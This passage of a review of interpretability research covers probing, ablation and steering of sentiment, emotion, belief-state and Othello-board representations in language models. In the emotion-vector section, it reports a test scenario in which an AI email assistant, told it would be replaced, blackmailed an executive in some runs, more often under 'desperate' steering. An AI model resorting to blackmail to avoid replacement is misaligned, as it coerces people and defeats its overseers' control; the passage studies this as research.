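Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Removing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions much more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property would hurt BERT's predictions.

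Removing a property might also remove others that tend to occur with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer to use them. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the missing labels could account for the loss. With grammatical relations, it recovered to only 73.8%. We can learn little from the second result, because that experiment removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing the same number at random did nearly as much damage.

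The result for phrases is also limited because BERT's input included the words it was predicting, so it mostly had to repeat them. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT therefore seems to use a little of this information at its last layer. It may use more in earlier layers, which this experiment did not change.

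### A sentiment direction in transformers

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, carried out the first full study of this kind on sentiment in transformers. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion weights. To find a direction, they filled a template with different words, as in "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and recorded the activations at the adjective. They then tried five methods:

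- subtract the average activations for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones;
- sort the activations into two clusters without labels and take the difference between the centers (k-means);
- find the line along which the activations vary most, also without labels (principal component analysis);
- fit a logistic regression probe;
- search for the direction that changes the model's answer most when patched (distributed alignment search, or DAS).

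In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. None had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy approximations of a single direction. The template probably made the directions more similar, because its sentences differ in little besides sentiment. The lowest cosine, 0.73, corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees, so the methods agree only roughly.

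The readout reflects negation as well as whether a word is usually positive. In 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the researchers compared the readout at the negated word in the first and tenth layers. It changed between positive and negative in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method. Counting favorable and unfavorable words would be enough for the two-word reviews, but it couldn't produce this change. However, the examples are few and simple.

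To test whether the directions affect the model's answers, the researchers took pairs of texts with opposite sentiments and patched the readout from one into the other at a single layer of Pythia-1.4B. They used template sentences containing new adjectives, and 460 pairs of phrases from the SST movie reviews that the model had classified correctly. The table shows how often the answer flipped at the best layer for each method.

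| Direction | Template sentences (%) | SST phrases (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Difference between averages | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Logistic regression | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| K-means | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Principal component | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Patching a direction learned from a few dozen adjectives clearly affected the model's answers on real phrases. But even the best direction left nearly half of those answers unchanged, and a probe's direction left more than four-fifths unchanged. The 53.5% flip rate may also overstate how precisely the patch controlled the answers. If the patch simply erased the model's information about sentiment and the model then gave every phrase the same answer, about half of the answers would flip. On the template sentences, all of the answers flipped, so the patch must have reversed the model's estimate of sentiment.

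Tigges and colleagues suggest several reasons why the direction doesn't account for everything. It may be only the main component of several more specific sentiment directions, which would fit Du and colleagues' finding that much of the difference between a typical pair of texts lies outside the shared direction. Other parts of the model may also compensate when one part is changed. DAS does best partly because it searches for whatever direction changes the model's answer, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit or push activations outside their normal range.

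### Opinions stored at commas

Ablation had a larger effect. Tigges and colleagues used SST sentences that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly without examples, so its accuracy started at 100%. When they removed the DAS direction at every token and layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%, although this probably disturbed the activations less.

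Then they removed the direction only at commas, and accuracy fell by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect. A comma expresses no opinion, so the model must have copied or summarized information from the preceding words at that position. Replacing all activations at each comma with the average activations for commas lowered accuracy by 19 points, which suggests that nearly everything the commas contributed to the classification lay along the one direction.

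In another test, Pythia-2.8B read short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and then predicted how one of them would feel about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues patched in information from stories with the preferences reversed. Patching only the words before the commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, and patching both reduced it by 75%. The researchers held the model's attention fixed, because otherwise it could have stopped using the information at the commas.

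Punctuation mattered more when the model had to carry the information across more tokens. In prompts with periods after the preferences, patching the periods had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each preference, the ratio rose to 1.15. These models therefore seem to do some of the adding up before they use the total.

In most of these tests, the model judges a text, whereas the compression argument is about predicting ordinary text. But Tigges and colleagues also steered GPT-2 as it continued a favorable review, and the continuations became steadily more negative as they increased the steering strength. Like the result for the 2017 unit, this shows that the direction affects ordinary predictions, but it doesn't show how much the direction improves them.

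### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extended this approach from positive and negative sentiment to 171 emotions. They work at Anthropic and studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told it not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym, so a character might have sweaty palms but could not be "nervous". They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion from the 50th token on. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions from each emotion's average. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral texts, since these sometimes interfered with the readouts. This produced one vector for each emotion.

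To check that the vectors respond to more than vocabulary, the researchers varied a single number in otherwise fixed messages. In one message, a user has taken either 1,000 or a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, feels great and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" readout showed no clear difference between the doses in the early layers, but in later layers it was higher for the larger dose, especially just before the model's reply. The user expresses no fear in either version, so the model has to combine the number with learned information about the drug. This controls for wording much more tightly than comparing favorable and unfavorable reviews.

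They then tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. The model chose between every pair of 64 activities, which ranged from explaining science to defrauding the elderly. They used these choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Activities with a higher "blissful" readout tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those with a higher "hostile" readout tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

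They steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the rest unchanged. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gained 212 points would win about 77% of its comparisons with one that previously had the same rating, and an activity that lost 303 would win about 15%.

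The researchers repeated the experiment with 35 emotion vectors at the same strength, which controls for the size of the disturbance in a way that comparing steered activities with unsteered ones doesn't. Each vector's effect on the ratings closely matched the correlation between its readout and the ratings before any steering (r = 0.85). General damage from adding a large vector wouldn't produce this pattern.

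The strength of the steering is a bigger concern. The preference test used a strength of 0.5, meaning that each added vector was half as long as the model's typical activations. When the researchers steered the model with "blissful" at 0.3 and asked it to describe fraud against the elderly, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its description no longer mentioned fraud and was about brightening someone's day. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the steering obscuring what the activity was.

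Much weaker steering also had large effects. In one scenario, an earlier version of the model acted as a company's email assistant and learned that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to 0%. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so a single direction from unpleasant to pleasant couldn't explain the results.

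### Did these features come from predicting text?

Sofroniew and colleagues explain the vectors with a version of the compression argument. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that represents people's emotions can better predict what they write. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, and the model uses what it learned about people to play that role.

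To see what this later training changed, they applied the same vectors to the base model, which had learned only from predicting text. Readouts taken just before a reply correlated between the two models at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Later training raised the readouts for emotions like "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered those for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The base model had similar preferences, except that it was less averse to unsafe and misaligned activities.

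These results suggest that later training mostly adjusted representations that already existed. But Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that each vector meant the same thing in both models and did not measure whether the directions had changed. The compression argument predicts that a base model will have these representations, but finding them there doesn't show that the pressure to predict well produced them.

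Sofroniew and colleagues found what they call "functional emotions", which are patterns of behavior modeled on people under the influence of an emotion and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. They also didn't find a lasting emotional state. The readouts mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the model can retrieve information about earlier emotions when needed.

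In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even this claims too much. They leave aside whether the model is conscious. They argue that an emotion has two functions: it interprets a situation in light of its context, and it reorganizes how a person thinks and acts. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention and speeds up their decisions, and these changes outlast the moment. They see partial evidence of the first function in Claude, but say that the vectors affect its output like any other feature of the context. In their view, the model has learned to represent emotion concepts, which falls short of having functional emotions.

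One of their arguments seems weak. They contrast Claude's consistent vector for each emotion with brain-imaging research, in which the same emotion produces different patterns on different occasions. But each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average can be stable even when individual cases vary widely, as in Du and colleagues' data. The vectors therefore don't show that Claude represents every instance of fear in the same way.

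Their other argument is that steering would have to produce sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the kinds of responses the model gives. A transformer does the same sequence of operations for every token, but its attention to earlier words depends on its activations, so researchers could measure whether steering it toward "afraid" makes it attend more to threats. The two sides disagree less about learned concepts than the titles suggest, since both accept that the model represents emotion concepts and that changing these representations changes what it writes.

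### Two ablation studies that seem to disagree

If adding emotion vectors changes a model's output, removing them should too. Two studies from 2026 tested this on sentiment classification and got very different numbers.

Radwan (2026) reported in *Nine Emotion Centroids* that removing one direction cut the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on SST by 37.2 percentage points. To find the direction, he averaged the model's activations for about 50 short texts in each of nine categories (eight emotions and neutral), then took the line along which the nine averages differed most.

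In November, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, reported tests on two smaller Qwen models. They used labeled Reddit comments to compute directions for eight emotions, then removed all seven dimensions that these directions span. On TweetEval, a set of tweets, the models lost only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than they did from an equally large random change. On SST, the corresponding losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

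Much of the gap exists because the numbers measure different things. The table compares the setups and gives losses on SST from removing the directions completely, before subtracting any control.

| | Radwan | Khan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-3B |
| What they removed | One direction | Seven dimensions |
| Where | Every layer and token | One layer, only the tokens of the text |
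| Source of the answers | A separate classifier | The model's own probabilities |
| Random controls | 3 | 50 |
| Loss on SST (points) | 5.5, 15.8, 37.2 | 1.5, 4.2 |

Khan and colleagues' figures are small partly because they removed only part of the emotion component, to match the size of the change from removing seven random dimensions. The emotion directions accounted for 4.66% and 8.10% of the activations' squared length in their models, and the random ones for only 0.77% and 0.35%. Removing the emotion component completely lowered the models' TweetEval scores by 9.33 and 9.67 points, while removing the random dimensions lowered them by 0.78 and 0.46.

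The squared length of the change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so matching 4.66% to 0.77% means removing about 41% of the component in the smaller model, and the fraction is about 21% in the larger one. The matched test therefore left most of the emotion information in place. It shows that a small disturbance along the emotion directions does more harm than an equally small one elsewhere, but not how much the models depend on those directions. Another way to match the disturbances would be to remove the emotion directions completely and compare that with removing a larger number of random directions, about 42 in the smaller model and 166 in the larger.

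Radwan reports that the effect of ablating the sentiment direction in Qwen3-8B was 196 standard deviations above the results for random directions, but he estimated that standard deviation from only three random directions. He also matched the random directions to the sentiment direction in length, which makes no difference to ablation, but did not match how much of the activations they removed.

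It may matter even more that the answers came from a classifier and not from Qwen3-8B itself. Radwan trained the classifier on the model's unaltered activations and then applied it to the altered ones. Such a classifier can fail even if the model still has the information. Suppose it adds two readouts and labels a review favorable if the total is above 5. The readouts are 4 and 2 on favorable reviews, and 3 and 1 on unfavorable ones, so the totals are 6 and 4. Removing the direction behind the first readout leaves totals of 2 and 1. The classifier now labels every review unfavorable and is right half of the time, although the second readout still separates the two groups perfectly. In Radwan's test, the classifier's accuracy fell to 50.46%.

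Radwan's steering results raise the same doubt. Adding the direction had almost no effect on the sentiment of text written by Qwen3-8B, the model with the largest loss from ablation, but it did affect the sentiment of text from Llama-3-8B, which had the smallest loss. If Qwen3-8B depended on the direction as heavily as its 37.2-point loss suggests, we would expect adding it to have a larger effect. Radwan attributes the difference to how each family of models was pretrained.

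The choice of layers could also explain some of the gap. When Khan and colleagues changed the text's tokens at one layer, the model could still use information that earlier layers had already copied from the text to the tokens after it. Radwan's ablation at every layer prevented this. He suggests that Qwen3-8B was especially vulnerable because it represents sentiment mainly in its last layers and has no earlier copy. However, his layer numbers are inconsistent, since he places the same relative depth of 86% at layer 23 in one part of the paper and layer 31 in another.

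Differences between models also matter. Radwan used the same procedure on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which are about the same size, and the losses were 5.5 and 37.2 points, respectively. The two studies had no models in common.

A large loss can also occur in a model's own answers, without a separate classifier. Pythia-2.8B lost 38 points when Tigges and colleagues ablated their sentiment direction at every layer, but they had chosen that direction for its effect on the answers. Radwan and Khan and colleagues derived their directions from emotions, which overlap only partly with sentiment. In Khan and colleagues' models, the seven emotion dimensions covered 57% to 59% of the squared length of a sentiment direction fitted to tweets, and 41% to 50% of one fitted to SST. That may be one reason the effect on SST was weaker, although the samples also differed in other ways. With 600 sentences, a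 loss of 0.66 points amounts to about four sentences, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Steering gave a clearer result on the same dataset. Khan and colleagues fitted a sentiment direction to SST, scaled it to 5% of the activations' length, and added it to the activations. In the larger model, this multiplied the odds of "positive" against "negative" by about 10, while the most effective of 50 random directions multiplied them by 1.6. The model is therefore sensitive to sentiment directions on SST. To find out how much models rely on these directions, researchers could completely ablate a similar one in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They could then measure the losses using the models' own answers and compare them with the losses from random changes of the same size.

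## Experiments on artificial data with a known hidden structure

Nobody knows the lowest loss a predictor could reach on real reviews, so nobody can say exactly when a network compresses them well enough. Researchers who generate the training text can calculate this minimum. They choose the hidden variables, so they can work out the ideal predictor's probabilities and belief state after every symbol. The average log loss of those probabilities is the lowest possible loss, and the gap between it and a network's loss is the average number of extra bits the network uses per symbol.

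In the two-word reviews with fixed opinions, the first word takes 1 bit to encode. After "good", the ideal probability of another "good" is 0.68, so the second word needs at least 0.904 bits on average. A network that reaches 0.904 must be making the ideal prediction, while one that needs a full bit for the second word may be ignoring the first. Researchers can then check what the activations represent in a network that has almost reached the lowest possible loss.

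### Belief states as points in a triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models, which are processes with a hidden state that changes at random and affects which symbol comes next. One, called Mess3, is similar to the reviews with changing moods but has three hidden states. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The process then produces a letter. The most likely letter is A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3. It has a probability of 0.85, and the other two letters have 0.075 each.

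| Letters so far | P(state 1) | P(state 2) | P(state 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (none) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| AA | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AB | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| BA | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about the state. Each letter has a formula that moves every point, squeezing the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. Repeating this for every sequence of letters produces a fractal, a pattern whose parts resemble the whole. The theory therefore predicts an intricate shape that researchers would be unlikely to find by accident.

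The transformer had four layers with 64 activations each and took at most 10 letters as input. Its training data did not include the hidden states. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from its final activations to the three probabilities, and the regression's outputs reproduced the fractal. They also did so when the regression was fitted on 20% of the data and tested on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the outputs collapsed to the center of the triangle. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and the regression became more accurate as the transformer's loss fell.

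However, experiments on Mess3 can't show that the network tracks anything beyond the next letter. The probability that the next letter is A is always 0.11 plus 0.66 times the probability of state 1, and the same holds for the other letters and states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that no linear probe can therefore distinguish beliefs from next-letter predictions.

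Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Once the position in the cycle is known, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit still matters for predicting the third. If the network represented only its prediction for the next bit, it would represent a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 in the same way.

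Shai and colleagues measured the distances between pairs of belief states as the network represented them. The true distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these distances (an R² of 0.95), while distances between next-bit predictions accounted for only 31%. However, no single layer contained the whole belief state. The regression could recover it only from the activations of all layers together, so it was readable in a weaker sense than in Mess3. This is consistent with a transformer's ability to look back at earlier symbols, which means it need not hold a complete summary in one place.

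A linear readout isn't necessary for the lowest loss, either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly but doesn't represent the belief states linearly. Good prediction alone therefore can't explain why the trained networks represent them linearly.

### From toy processes to ordinary-looking text

Shai and colleagues tested whether belief states can be read from a network, but not whether the network uses them. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) adds a causal test on transformers trained on pairs of interacting processes. Replacing the network's belief about one process with a different belief steered its predictions, and this worked for each belief individually.

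A network can save much space by storing its beliefs about independent variables separately. Ten independent yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, so a joint belief state needs 1,023 numbers, while separate beliefs need only 10. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that networks use the separate form even when they have enough dimensions for the joint one, so saving space can't be the only reason. This matters for sentiment because a review has many hidden variables, and a separate direction for opinion is easier to find than one mixed with topic and style.

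The result also isn't specific to transformers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks represent the same belief geometry linearly. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tested existing language models that had not been trained on these processes, using prompts that contained long sequences from a hidden Markov model. After at least 15,000 tokens, linear probes recovered the belief states better than they recovered shuffled or random ones.

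All of these processes are much simpler than language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to real language by having Google's Gemma-2-2B write ordinary text while he steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbors. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million weights from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text.

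He could calculate the ideal belief state because he knew the ring's probabilities and could run Gemma with each of the eight directions. An observer with all this information would identify the active direction 76.2% of the time. A linear readout of the new network's activations did so 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The network achieved about 71% of the possible improvement over guessing, although it never had access to Gemma. The R² for the belief state itself was 0.49, far from the near-perfect recovery of the fractal in Mess3.

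Most of that score came from recognizing the current direction from recent words. A control network trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The two networks did equally well before the first change of direction in each document, when knowing the ring can't help.

But only the network trained on the ring arranged the eight directions in the ring's order. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each direction, using only tokens from before the first change. He then checked how well the eight averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders, and the true order fitted best. The directions were unrelated in Gemma, so the arrangement must have come from how the hidden variable changed over time. Something similar might explain why some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

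Each token also carried only 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the planted variable, and most of the network's activations served other purposes. A weak latent variable can thus become partly readable in a network that is still far from ideal.

### A board that the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. A record of the game lists only the squares played. The positions and colors of the discs are therefore hidden, although the list of moves determines them.

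In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, they trained another network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

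They then probed for whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, with error rates of at least 20.4%, only slightly better than on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified more than 25% on the untrained network, so the probe couldn't have computed the board by itself.

To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those positions couldn't have appeared in the training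 data, so Othello-GPT must apply something like the rules to the board it represents.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe can read the board from the same network when discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent. The probe was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75.0% when discs were labelled black or white.

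Labeling a disc as black or white gives the same information as labeling it as the current player's or the opponent's, provided we know whose turn it is. Suppose one readout is 1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and another is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black if their product is 1. No weighted sum of the two readouts equals this product, so a linear probe fails on color even though both numbers are available. If researchers had tried only linear probes for black and white, they might have concluded that the network had no clear representation of the board.

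Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. Changing the owner of a disc this way cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02.

But its internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happens more often toward the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have a simpler method for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions in late positions, so it seems to use both methods.

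Later work repeated the main finding in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labels. The models had learned similar features of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) makes the task harder by mixing games with different rules, so the same list of moves can lead to different boards.

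### Equal losses, different representations

These experiments show that training for prediction can produce readable latent variables. Testing whether a low loss is enough by itself to produce them requires comparing networks with the same loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using networks that predict a hidden word from the words on both sides.

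Liu and colleagues generated their main dataset from a random artificial grammar with 200 words and 50 grammatical categories. The grammar starts with one category for the whole sentence, splits it into two smaller ones, and continues until it reaches the words. They regard the categories, which never appear in the text, as stand-ins for properties like sentiment and syntax. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 in natural-log units.

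They compared three ways of reaching almost the same loss:

- ordinary training;
- adversarial training, which also used labels to make the categories hard for a new classifier to learn;
- a lookup table, whose activations for each word are simply the correct probabilities of all 200 words.

The table shows how accurately a linear probe recovered the category of the whole sentence and the category of a 16-word span. In both cases, the probe chose among all 50 categories.

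| Network | Loss | Whole sentence (%) | 16-word span (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table had the lowest loss and the least readable categories. Its probe made almost three times as many errors on whole sentences as the normally trained network's probe, though the table's loss was only 0.008 lower than the network's, or about 0.012 bits per word. So even perfect compression doesn't guarantee that a latent variable will be as easy as possible for a linear probe to find.

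The result also limits the explanation by Saunshi and colleagues, who derived a classifier's success from the model's word probabilities. The probe on the lookup table was given the true probabilities but still did worse than the probe on ordinary activations. Ordinary training must have organized the information in a way that those probabilities don't.

All three networks still did far better than guessing. The correct probabilities already contain a lot of linearly readable information about the category. Two of the networks are also highly artificial. One was trained to hide the category, which nobody would normally do, and the other is a lookup table whose activations Liu and colleagues calculated instead of training it. The experiment shows that low loss is compatible with worse representations, but not that ordinary training often produces them.

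Even without any sabotage, probing accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off, and larger networks beat smaller ones with nearly the same loss. Increasing the size improved probing accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar and by 4.5 points on text from a hidden Markov model. A third dataset consisted of text generated by a small language model called OPT, using only its 2,000 most common tokens. As networks trained on that text grew, they also classified the sentiment of real movie-review sentences from SST more accurately, although their loss had stopped improving.

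### Flat minima and matching brackets

Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to the flatness of the solutions. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, a and b, the correct output is 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)². The weights 1 and 1 give a loss of zero, and so do 10 and 0.1. The first solution is flatter, because adding 0.01 to b raises the loss to 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the second.

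Their measure is the trace of the Hessian, which adds up how sharply the loss curves as each weight changes. In the example, the trace is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for the first solution and about 200 for the second.

Training can favor flat solutions even after the loss stops falling. Each update uses a small random sample of text, and words are never fully predictable, so the updates keep changing the weights. Liu and colleagues prove that these changes are larger in directions where the loss curves more sharply. As a result, the weights drift toward flatter solutions with the same loss. The proof covers stochastic gradient descent with a very small learning rate, and it assumes that the best solutions form a smooth, connected surface. Liu and colleagues trained most of their networks with a different method, AdamW.

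Their measurements fit this account. The normally trained network had a trace of 8.01 and identified the category of eight-word spans with 55.7% accuracy, while the adversarially trained one had a trace of 19.34 and an accuracy of 50.2%. As normally trained networks got larger, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy on one task rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. A large network can reproduce the function of any smaller one, so its flattest solution is at least as flat as the smaller network's.

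An artificial language illustrates why flatness might help. Each sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the network must predict one that is hidden. In "( ( ) ( ) _", there are three opening brackets and two closing ones, so the missing bracket must be a closing one. A network could solve this with two units, one measuring any excess of opening brackets and the other any excess of closing brackets. Alternatively, it could use many units with random weights and learn to combine their outputs so that every prediction is right.

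Both networks predict perfectly, but they differ on a new task, calculating the excess of one type of bracket over the other in random strings. In the original sentences, the numbers of visible opening and closing brackets always differ by exactly one, so the random units need to work only for that case, while the counting units work for any difference.

The counting solution is also flatter. Only one of its two units is active at a time, whereas the random solution has many active units whose contributions partly cancel. Liu and colleagues prove that, for this simplified one-layer network, the flattest solution transfers perfectly to the new task with high probability (at least 99.9% with 10 labeled strings).

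It is unclear how far this explanation extends. The two-weight example shows that flatness can change without any real change in what a probe could read, because rescaling an activation leaves the same information in the same direction. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that sharper solutions often appear when training includes techniques meant to prevent overfitting, and that these solutions can perform better on new data.

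Follow-up studies with language models also give conflicting results about flatness. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that a short phase of training for flatness made a model with a billion weights forget less during later training. But *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that flatness didn't reliably help predict which fine-tuned models did better among those with equal loss.

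The basic finding, that models with equal losses can differ in important ways, has held up better. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the optimizer used to train models with 130 million to 3 billion weights on ordinary data such as web text, mathematics and code. Their method favors weights that are close to a good solution for each kind of data separately, as well as for the mixture. The largest model's training loss was nearly the same as with a standard optimizer, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved by 15%. They attribute this improvement to the closeness of the solutions, not to flatness. They measured task performance, though, so the result doesn't show that any concept became easier to read.

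Theory gives a reason to expect such differences. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows that even linear networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, which affects what a linear readout can recover. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that standard training tends to produce several mechanisms where one reusable concept would do. This is still a hypothesis, and the results on belief states and Othello give some reason to doubt that it always holds.

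Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used simplified data and that reaching the lowest possible loss on real text is currently impractical. Their networks also predicted hidden words instead of the next word, so their loss isn't the compressed length of the text. On real text, lowering the loss could still improve representations for a long time before differences between networks with the same loss matter more than further reductions.

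### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reported the best-known negative result. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' positions. It did so almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

They wanted to know whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics or some other way to continue an orbit. They tested how it generalized instead of probing its activations. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, a little further training should be enough to teach it a new quantity that depends simply on masses, positions and velocities. They call this test an inductive bias probe.

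After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the remaining forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 other solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its answers. The formula was different for each of five samples and never resembled Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

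Part of this test may have been impossible to pass. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. The positions therefore contain very little information about the planet's mass, which is in the formula and which the comparison model received directly. This can't easily explain the poor results for our solar system, where the network had some of the true forces for the planets.

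Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how positions were encoded by Vafa and colleagues, who had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate token. Before training, the token vectors for neighboring intervals are no more alike than any others, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. In the released network, a linear readout of the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Distances calculated from the recovered coordinates would be unreliable, and the force of gravity depends on distance.

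Liu, Sanborn and colleagues gave their own transformers exact coordinates for a single planet and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They varied how many past positions the network could use. The table gives approximate R² values for linear probes.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the orbit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

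The formula for the next position suggests why. The next position is roughly twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus the acceleration times the square of the time step. A network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. But one that sees 100 can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits are ellipses.

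The networks that saw more positions also predicted the orbits more accurately, because many slightly wrong points still determine an ellipse well, while two points give only a rough estimate of speed. In this experiment, better prediction favored a different concept from the force the researchers had in mind, so choosing the network with the lowest error would mean choosing the one that represents the force less clearly.

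This reply doesn't overturn the original result, because Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used simpler orbits and tested their networks with probes. We don't know whether the network that represents force accurately would also follow Newton's laws when generalizing to new tasks.

### Why Othello appears on both sides

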